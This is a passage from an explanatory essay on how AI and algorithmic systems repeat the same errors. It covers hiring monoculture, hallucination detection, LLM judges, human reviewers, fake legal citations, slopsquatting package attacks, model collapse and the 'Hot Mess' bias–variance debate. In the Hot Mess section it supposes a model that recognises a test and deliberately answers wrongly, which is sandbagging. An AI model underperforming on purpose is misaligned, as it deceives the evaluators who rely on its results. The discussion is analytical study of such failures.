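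A guarantee that firms will get at least half of the best possible total value from their hires still permits a heavy loss, and Kleinberg and colleagues constructed an example in which the total comes arbitrarily close to half. The guarantee also covers only the hires' value to the firms, so every firm could reject the same person even when the total is close to the best possible.

### The case against excluding someone everywhere

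The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that such exclusion is unfair, a position that Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) develop further in *Algorithmic Pluralism*. Creel and Hellman concede that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but does not wrong the other applicants, because employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. Rejecting someone because of race does wrong that person, but not because the criterion is arbitrary.

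A rejected applicant can normally try another employer, but not if most employers use a tool with the same arbitrary criterion. Exclusion from a large part of the job market does serious harm, so it needs a justification, and a criterion that does not even help the employers cannot provide one. Creel and Hellman add that even a useful criterion may not justify the exclusion if it is wide enough. They see the repetition as the problem, so making the tool less arbitrary would not fully solve it.

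This objection applies even without discrimination between groups, because a tool could treat men and women, and every racial group, equally well on average and still reject the same few people for every job.

Employers may not need to share a whole algorithm for this to happen. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether sharing components, such as training data, makes several systems fail the same people. Their measure is:

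H = share of people whom every system fails/product of the systems' failure rates

If two systems each misclassify 10% of people and their errors are independent, 1% of people are expected to be misclassified by both. If the actual share is 3%, H, the ratio of the actual share to the expected share, is 3.

Bommasani and colleagues trained small models on German credit records and US census data. Within each dataset, they trained models for different tasks, such as predicting who had a job and who had health insurance, on either the same people or different people. Error rates were nearly identical, but H, which measures how much the models' errors overlap, was generally higher when the models had learned from the same people. In the census data, H was close to 1 for racial groups and higher for individuals, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed most of the overlap.

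Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. In a test of detecting whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace, failures overlapped most among models trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had expected. With text, where they could compare only groups, failures overlapped most when the shared model was left unchanged. Adjusting less than 0.1% of its parameters reduced the overlap about as much as adjusting all of them.

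Some people are harder for any system to classify, so H can exceed 1 even when the systems share nothing. Suppose two unrelated systems never misclassify half of the population and each misclassify 20% of the other half. Each misclassifies 10% of people overall, and both misclassify the same 2%, so H is 2. The comparison between shared and separate training data is better evidence of the effect of sharing, since hard cases affect both. But the systems in that comparison performed different tasks, whereas employers using similar tools usually make much the same decision.

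### The reply that the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, deny that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job however the firms rank them. Rejection by one firm also does not imply rejection by the next, even if both use the same ranking, because once the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next firm's top candidate.

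In one example, candidates A, B and C apply to two firms that each have one job. Firm 1 hires first, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, it can take six forms, and C goes without a job in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible combinations. C goes without a job in the six where Firm 1 puts A first and Firm 2 puts B above C, and in the six where Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 puts A above C. That is 12 of 36, so C's chance of going without a job is one third whether or not the firms share a ranking.

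When firms rank candidates separately, C can go unhired even if neither firm ranks C last. If Firm 1's order is A, C, B and Firm 2's is B, C, A, then Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires B.

Hedden and Raghavan make a similar argument about groups. If every available algorithm ranked all the members of some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm would be more likely than separate ones to leave a whole group without jobs. If no algorithm ranked a whole group at the bottom, only separate algorithms could leave one without jobs, through an unlucky combination of rankings.

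The reply is correct about how many people go without jobs, but it doesn't address which people do. In the example with A, B and C, the rankings are random, so no candidate has a better claim to a job than another. Creel and Hellman object to exclusion without good reason, which can become more common even if the total number of people excluded stays the same. In the earlier example with candidates worth 10, 5 and 0, exactly one candidate went without a job each time, but it was the best candidate slightly more often under the shared algorithm. Peng and Garg likewise found that a shared algorithm raises the risk of going without a job for some well-qualified applicants, though not for applicants as a whole.

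### Where the number of places is not fixed

The reply also depends on jobs being limited in number and each person taking only one. Suppose A, B and C instead apply to two lenders, and each lender approves the top two people on its list. With a shared ranking, both lenders refuse C in 2 of 6 cases. With separate rankings, both refuse C only if both rank C last, which happens in 4 of 36 cases, or one ninth. The shared ranking always leaves one of the three applicants without a loan, while separate rankings do so in only a third of cases.

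Hedden and Raghavan accept that fixed thresholds have this effect, but answer that the comparison assumes there are more jobs under separate algorithms. This is a good answer for hiring, because firms with vacancies can lower their standards until they fill them. They extend it to lending, arguing that lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money and that a house can usually have only one mortgage. This seems less convincing, since a lender that refuses everyone it expects to lose money on has no reason to accept C just because a rival has lent to A.

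Separate thresholds have a drawback, too, because they can let more bad borrowers get loans. Suppose each of two lenders refuses 10% of the people who would repay and approves 10% of those who would not. If the lenders share a system, 10% of good borrowers can't get a loan from either, and 10% of bad borrowers can get one. If their errors are independent, only 1% of good borrowers can't get a loan, but 19% of bad borrowers can.

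The reply is weakest for public benefits. Everyone who meets the legal conditions has a right to the payment, so wrongly refusing one person does not free a place for another. If the agencies for housing, childcare and unemployment all used the same faulty fraud score, a family could lose all three kinds of support and nobody else would gain. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that film awards are similar, because every jury can choose the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later research.

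First-round screening of job applicants is a mixed case. Each firm interviews a limited number of people, but one person can attend every interview, so a shared ranking can give all the interviews to the same applicants. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview usually does little for someone who does not get the job. That is reasonable if firms keep returning to their lists until they have filled every vacancy, but they note that firms may instead pursue the same candidates and fail to hire anyone. An interview can also show that a low score was wrong, and a person whom every firm screens out never gets one.

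Jain and colleagues propose judging how serious each case is by using Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks in opportunity. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects, and the more strictly it controls access. A score that automatically stops several benefits is therefore worse than one that recruiters treat as a weak hint. Jain and colleagues argue that reducing severe bottlenecks is urgent, even when the criterion is legitimate.

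### Several algorithms, random choice or a combined ranking

The most direct remedy is for institutions to use different algorithms. Peng and Garg tested this with census data from Texas. They trained simple models to predict whether a person's income was above a certain level from two facts about them, then had five simulated firms hire 1,000 people each. In 47 of 50 trials, the firms hired more high earners when each used a different model than when they all shared one, whichever of the five it was. With data from California, this happened in only 19 trials, but in 44 the firms with different models still hired more high earners than the average for the five shared models.

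In those trials, variety often improved accuracy, but the models in each set differed in accuracy by at most five percentage points. If one algorithm is much better than the rest, variety means some firms must use a worse one. Variety also helps less when the algorithms make the same mistakes, as language models from different companies often do.

Creel and Hellman recommend choosing at random between algorithms that are about equally good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and one program misses only Juan while another misses only Alice. If five employers all use the first program, none will consider Juan. If each employer instead tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which program to use, the chance that all five miss Juan is 1 in 32. The average number of errors per employer stays at one. If the second program missed two qualified applicants, the average would rise to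 1.5.

The employers would have to toss their coins separately, because if the software company tossed one coin per applicant and sent every employer the result, someone could still be rejected by all of them. Random choice also can't create more jobs, so in hiring it mainly changes who bears the risk. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something that cannot be divided should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan object that applicants differ in merit, so fairness may require giving the job to the best one. Their objection has little force when the available algorithms cannot tell who is best.

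Hedden and Raghavan also consider an ensemble, which combines several algorithms into one, for instance by averaging their scores. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, while the errors in each firm's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5. The ensemble produced the best hires, followed closely by separate algorithms, and a single ordinary algorithm was somewhat worse.

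These results assume independent errors. Averaging 25 scores then reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 0.5 to 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to about 0.29. An ensemble also needs every firm's data and judgments. If recruiters supply them, the firms still have to pay the people the algorithm was meant to replace. The ensemble should make fewer mistakes, but it still produces a single ranking. If all lenders apply the same threshold to its scores, anyone wrongly scored below that threshold will get no loan from any of them.

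Mistakes in a shared system can also go undiscovered, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to such a system. Firms mostly learn how well people perform by hiring them. If the first few people with an unusual background do badly by chance, a shared system may rank similar applicants so low that no firm hires them and gets the evidence to correct the ranking. In simulated hiring over 200 rounds, separate firms lost less value through poor choices than firms that started with the same information, and an ensemble lost even less.

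One way to correct such mistakes is to give extra credit to applicants about whom the system is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li and others, which used interview and hiring data from a large American company and found that this approach selected a more demographically diverse group than choosing the applicants with the highest estimates. The drawback is that some hires will look worse at the time than the available alternatives.

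Any of these remedies may require coordination. Bommasani and colleagues point out that no single organisation causes exclusion across a whole market, and one acting alone may be unable to fix it. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because a firm with new information can hire good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. But that information has to be worth more than the accuracy the firm gives up by dropping the algorithm. In the two-firm example, a firm that returned to its own recruiters while its rival kept the algorithm would lower the average value of its hire from 6.19 to 6.14 and raise its rival's to 6.41.

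## How errors pass checks and return as sources

A shared mistake does less damage if somebody catches it before acting on it. The easiest checks are asking the model again, having another model grade the answer, or having a person look it over. These catch errors that vary between attempts fairly well, but an error that repeats can pass all of them and end up in a court filing, a report or a web page, where other models may later retrieve it.

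### Asking the same model again

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which revealed the error. Whole sentences are harder to compare than dates because they can express the same fact in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how much a model's answers varied in meaning rather than wording.

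Their program samples several answers to a question. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version of the method, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. Suppose a model answers a question about somebody's birthday five times, and the right date is 9 October:

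| Five answers | Size of each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "15 June", "June 15", "Born on 15 June", "3 July", "1 January" | 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 bits |
| 15 June in five different wordings | 5 | 0 |
| 9 October in five different wordings | 5 | 0 |

The calculation would flag the first set but not the second. It never uses the true date, so five matching wrong answers get the same score as five matching right ones.

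Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a measure based on exact wording. They aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change for irrelevant reasons such as random sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

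How often models repeat a wrong answer depends heavily on the task. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. Counting wrong answers repeated in different words would raise that figure. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on seven datasets. Among questions that led to a hallucination, the share where all the sampled answers fell into one group ranged from 39% for ambiguous trivia questions to 99% for summaries of financial texts.

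The 99% probably overstates how consistent the summaries were. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by similarity score, and two summaries that differ in a single figure can score as nearly identical. When they used the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups, the AUROC for GPT-5.4's summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75, so the summaries must have differed in some informative way.

Later detectors add other signals. Pawar and colleagues also measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the leading candidates for each token, which can reveal uncertainty even when all the sampled answers have the same meaning. In those cases, the measure was typically higher for hallucinations on six of the seven datasets, but between 21% and 56% of those hallucinations looked more certain than the median non-hallucinated answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the network's logits, on the grounds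 that probabilities show only how likely an answer is relative to the model's other answers. The diversity paper instead trains the model to vary its answers more, to make its uncertainty visible.

These additions help, but they are still unreliable. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62 depending on the dataset, while the best of 13 methods for each dataset reached 0.67 to 0.81. None of the signals can detect an error that the model has learned as firmly as a fact.

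### Asking another model

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade answers in tests or supply rewards in training. Language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so a judge of a different design might seem safer.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They compared these with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments that people had also made, such as how well a student's essay met a criterion. They took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, then counted how often the three language models gave the same wrong verdict.

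| Decision model | Language models' verdicts that repeated the error | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The expected rates are based on how often each language model gave the same wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and human rating. They are high because they allow for habits that all the judges might share, such as strict grading. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

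This limits the usefulness of a common way to save money, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a better one. The cheap judge doesn't pass on its confident errors, and the better judge would mostly have repeated them anyway. With the three original language models as the second stage, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the most favorable threshold.

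Some of these errors may be reasonable verdicts. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. It is also doubtful that the Decider is independent, because its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples. But neither point makes a second model a better safeguard. If a judge shares a model's mistake and also supplies that model's training rewards, it will reward the model for repeating the mistake.

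### Asking a person

People can contribute knowledge that no model has, but they also tend to follow the advice they are given. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave participants advice that was right on 75% of trials. Participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the right advice. Even if every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer, they were right on at most 64% of trials, so they would have done better by always following the advice.

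Changing the interface affected how often people followed the advice but did not make them better at recognising errors. With one version, they followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the right advice but rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, where a human reviewer should matter most. The model was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time, so doubting the model was not much use without a way to find the answer.

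Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but only to a limited degree. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with right suggestion | Rated correctly with wrong suggestion |
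|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

Reviewers do better when they can check an AI's advice quickly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students review debt-collection cases with or without an AI assistant that quoted relevant passages from the case files. The students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing fact-checkers the evidence without the model's verdict helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

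General warnings seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people use AI advice and found that notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on wrong answers.

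### False citations in courts and reports

When a court notices a falsehood that got past these checks, it leaves a public record. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, collects such decisions from around the world in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually a citation, so the count leaves out false citations that no judge noticed.

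The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better models and tools and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. Part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older cases since then, so the counts for the latest quarters may rise too.

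Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but professionals make the same mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search.

The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), shows how a check can fail when it uses the same source as the error. Two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted apparent copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

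Paid experts have published invented sources too. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt test case. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the government published the report. One reference credited a colleague of his with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. Deloitte removed the false references in a corrected version, where it also disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed.

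### Package names that anyone can register

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code often includes a command to install a package, and sometimes that package doesn't exist. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models invent and wait for programmers to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

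The attack depends on repetition, because a name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% in none. Checking a name by asking the model again would therefore expose many of these errors but appear to confirm slightly more.

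Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the wider study with five newer models from four companies and about 200,000 pieces of code. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 were under 5% of the names but accounted for 42% of the false mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Each model answered each prompt only once, so these names recurred across different prompts and different companies' models.

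Churilov suggests that tutorials often use an informal name for a package and that all the models learn that name. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from a real package.

People registered only 25 of the 2,282 names, about 1%, within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malicious code. Researchers also reserve names to protect programmers, so a registration is not necessarily an attack. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers had previously used for malicious packages, which the registries have since removed.

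One safeguard is to check that a package exists before installing it. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names while the model is writing, to stop it from inventing any. But a check for existence stops working once an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu's detector in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) also examines each package's name and registry details. Half of the names it flagged already existed as low-quality imitations of well-known packages.

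### How a falsehood acquires a source

Once a false statement is on a web page, anyone who looks it up will find it there. In March 2023, James Vincent reported in The Verge that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was telling people that Google had shut down its rival chatbot, Bard. Bing cited a news article about a tweet in which Bard had made this false claim, and Bard had cited a joke on an internet forum. A reader could have counted two chatbots, a news article and a forum post in support of the claim, although all of them went back to that joke.

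News sites have also published false quotations. The New York Times issued a correction explaining that a remark it had attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI-generated summary of his views (quoted in Willison, 2026). Techdirt reported in June 2026 that a site called News-USA Today had, within two months, quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A search tool that retrieves such an article can repeat the quotation accurately and cite the article, so a checker that compares the answer with the source will find no error.

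Training can also bring a falsehood back. In a 2025 article in The Conversation, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues reported tracing "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that had appeared in 22 scientific papers. It seems to have begun when software scanned a 1950s article and joined words from two neighbouring columns. A translation error probably introduced it into later papers. When the researchers gave models passages from the original articles to continue, GPT-2 did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 and newer models such as GPT-4o did. The case shows how a few bad documents can give models a lasting error, which can then spread to papers people write with them.

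Recirculation of this kind also makes an error harder to detect, because wrong answers that used to vary become consistent. Suppose a website publishes 15 June as the birthday of the person born on 9 October, and other sites copy it. A model trained on those pages will probably give 15 June every time, so its semantic entropy falls to zero. A second model trained on the same pages will give the same answer, and anyone who looks up the date will find several sites that confirm it.

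### Model collapse is a different problem

Models trained on generated text can also lose variety, an effect called model collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Suppose 1% of documents mention some rare fact, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 100 documents for the next model to train on. The chance that none mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model cannot learn the fact or pass it on. Rare facts, styles and opinions therefore disappear first, and over many generations of models the output becomes less varied.

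This can happen even if every generated sentence is true. Recirculation, by contrast, requires only one false page and one round of retrieval or training, and the rest of the model's output can stay as varied as before.

Whether collapse occurs depends mainly on what happens to the original text. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, a language model deteriorated when each generation trained only on the previous one's output, but much less when 10% of the original data stayed in the mix. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that adding generated data to the existing collection, instead of replacing it, can prevent collapse. They proved this for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If the first model's error is E, then:

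error after n generations, replacing the data = nE

error after n generations, adding to the data ≤ (π²/6)E ≈ 1.64E

The second limit holds for any number of generations, and experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. Real training is closer to adding data than to replacing it, because the older text remains available. But the result assumes that the training set keeps growing. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that if a fixed share of the data is lower in quality because models generated it, larger training sets may eventually stop helping. Filtering generated data with an outside test, such as running the code or checking the proof, reduces the risk because the test adds information the model did not have.

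However, keeping the original text does not protect against recirculated falsehoods, because a collection that only grows also keeps the page with the wrong birthday.

### Checks that can catch a repeated error

A check can catch a repeated error only if it uses information that comes from neither the model nor the sources that caused the error. The most dependable check compares a random sample of decisions with the truth. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision.

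Worledge and colleagues used such a sample to check a court's decisions. They examined 188 debt-collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had ruled against a defendant by default. Research assistants read each file independently, taking about 14 minutes on average, and the researchers used the majority view of three assistants. The court's lawyers have about four minutes per case. The researchers found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and that in another 10% the court should have awarded less. Using the court's past decisions as the standard would have hidden all these errors.

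The reference data used to detect errors needs checking too. Earlier versions of Churilov's study compared package names with lists from 2025 and wrongly flagged some correct code as using invented packages. Checking against the live registries and removing these mistakes lowered every model's measured hallucination rate by about a fifth.

An independent method can also work if it relies on different information, not just a different company's model. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends comparing citations with court records using free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit. A search of those records would have exposed the fake cases in *Mata* at once. Someone would still have to read the real cases to see whether they support the lawyer's argument.

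Successful appeals can reveal a systematic error, but only if the organisation counts them by cause. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 300 people appeal successfully. If staff treat these as separate mistakes, as Australia's welfare department did with Robodebt, they will correct only those 300 files. Recording the reason for each reversal might show that 250 involved the same rule, and staff could then reopen every decision that used it, including those nobody appealed.

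A low number of appeals is weak evidence that a system works. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases at the Los Angeles court, so most of the faulty judgments would never have led to a complaint. Errors like the one in the American health-risk algorithm lead to no appeals, so they will be found only if somebody looks for them.

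## Describing these failures without goals or intentions

An organisation can find out whether an error repeats by counting cases, without a theory of what the system was trying to do. Statisticians describe the result by splitting the error into bias and variance. Philosophers have proposed richer descriptions, including the claim that chatbots produce "bullshit". These descriptions lead people to expect different failures, which can be compared with what models do.

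### One question, ten answers

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and A is right. Two models each answer it ten times, and both get it right four times. Model 1 picks B the other six times, while Model 2 picks B, C and D twice each.

To calculate bias and variance, we write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from the right answer, A, so it is 0 for A and 2 for any other option. Both models have an average error of 1.2.

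Model 1's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). The squared bias is the error of that average, or 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The variance is the average squared distance between the ten answers and their average, which comes to 0.48. Together they make up the whole error:

error = bias² + variance

| | Answers (A, B, C, D) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4, 6, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
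| Model 2 | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The last column is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance/error

For a set of questions, this is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 when the answers never vary and 1 when they are right on average and all the error comes from scatter.

The split helps in choosing a remedy. Taking the most common of the ten answers gives A with Model 2 but B with Model 1, so asking repeatedly helps only with Model 2.

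### Longer reasoning, larger models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to ask how advanced AI is likely to fail. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

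On every task, errors were more incoherent when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation: a long argument can plausibly end at more of the options than a short one can. The extra scatter would then come from the question rather than from a fault in the model. The correlation would still hold, but it would be doubtful that longer reasoning causes the scatter. Hägele and colleagues also found a result that adds to this doubt. When they raised the models' reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly in every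 model except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so the remaining error became more incoherent. In a survey, people judged more intelligent animals, people, organisations and AI models to be less coherent, but this measures opinions about coherence, not errors.

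The blogger RobertM pointed out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. One of the paper's authors replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets. Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post after the criticism, and it now calls the relationship between incoherence and intelligence inconsistent and describes the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding, which seems right.

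Averaging several answers reduced their variance, as the theory predicts. With o4-mini on the science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and the bias did not change. An agent that acts in the world can seldom average its attempts, because it cannot undo an action such as a payment and try again.

Error-incoherence also depends on the formula used to measure it. A model that picks one of four options at random, with complete certainty each time, scores 0.5 with the squared-difference formula and about 0.93 with the logarithmic formula that Hägele and colleagues mainly use. They found similar patterns with both formulas, so the comparisons are more reliable than any single value.

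### Bias without an objective

Hägele and colleagues call failures that come mostly from bias "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective" and compare failures that come mostly from variance to industrial accidents. They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail by accident than by steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have.

But a system can be biased without having a goal. The Australian rule that averaged people's income had no objective, yet its error-incoherence was zero because the same pay record always produced the same false debt. RobertM makes the same point with the example of a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. One of the paper's authors accepted that such a model would count as perfectly coherent.

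The measure can also make a deliberate failure look less systematic than a mechanical one. Suppose a model recognises a test that it would gain from failing, and picks B, C or D at random to avoid the right answer. Its squared bias is 1.33 and its variance is 0.67, so its error-incoherence is one third, compared with zero for the averaging rule. In comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, its author argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers did not want. That is true if researchers record whether the model passed, but not if they record which option it chose. To know which outcome to record, they would already need a good idea of the model's goal.

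RobertM also objects that the measure does not account for the size of the errors, so a model with almost no error can have an error-incoherence close to 1 and still be capable of great harm. The author replied that this would be a better situation, since an unwanted goal would at least not persist from one attempt to the next, but conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word for something closer to "cross-sample error-consistency".

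The paper contains a better account of bias, which it divides into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what the training rewards and what the developers intended. The American health-risk algorithm is a clear case of the second gap, because it predicted cost well but the hospitals needed it to predict illness. Hägele and colleagues expect this gap to dominate wherever developers specify objectives badly, since the other errors will shrink as models become more capable. A developer can look for such a gap without deciding whether the model pursues a goal.

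Variance needs a similar breakdown. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that a model may lose track of an instruction during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or have learned the wrong priorities. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should correct the first failure, and prompting the model to ask for more information should correct the second. Nobody had tried these changes on the hot mess paper's data when the post appeared, but they would help identify the cause of a failure, which a ratio of variance to error cannot do.

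### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means working from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will do what its maker built it to do, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing a chess computer cannot follow its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win.

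All three stances can be applied to the false dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday. The physical stance would in principle give the exact probability of each date, but this would take billions of calculations and would not explain why the model gave a date at all. Research that traces features or the commit-abstain circuit falls between the physical and design stances, because it describes what parts of the network do.

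The design stance gives a better prediction. Developers trained the model to continue text plausibly and probably rewarded right answers without penalising wrong ones, so one would expect it to give a date confidently, and to get it wrong if the training text rarely included the birthday. The intentional stance gives the wrong prediction if one makes the natural assumption that the model wants to follow instructions. The model was instructed to answer only if it knew, so a rational agent with that desire would have declined. One can instead attribute to the model a desire to look knowledgeable, but only after seeing the answer.

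The design stance can mislead too. Australia's welfare department built its program to find people who had under-reported their income, so anyone who relied on that purpose would have expected the debts to be real. Someone who read the rule in the code could have predicted the false debts to the dollar. A trained model has no such rule to read, because its developers chose a training process that determined the rest. The model may therefore have learned something nobody planned.

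Dennett's own view makes it harder to rule out goals. If treating something as an agent reliably predicts behavior that simpler descriptions miss, Dennett holds that it really has beliefs and desires. Knowing its mechanism does not change that, since people have mechanisms too. Critics think this view attributes minds too readily. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say, and argued that it would have no intelligence of its own.

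We can explain a particular failure without settling that dispute. We only need to ask whether attributing beliefs and desires improves our predictions, and for the averaging rule it does not.

### Is it bullshit?

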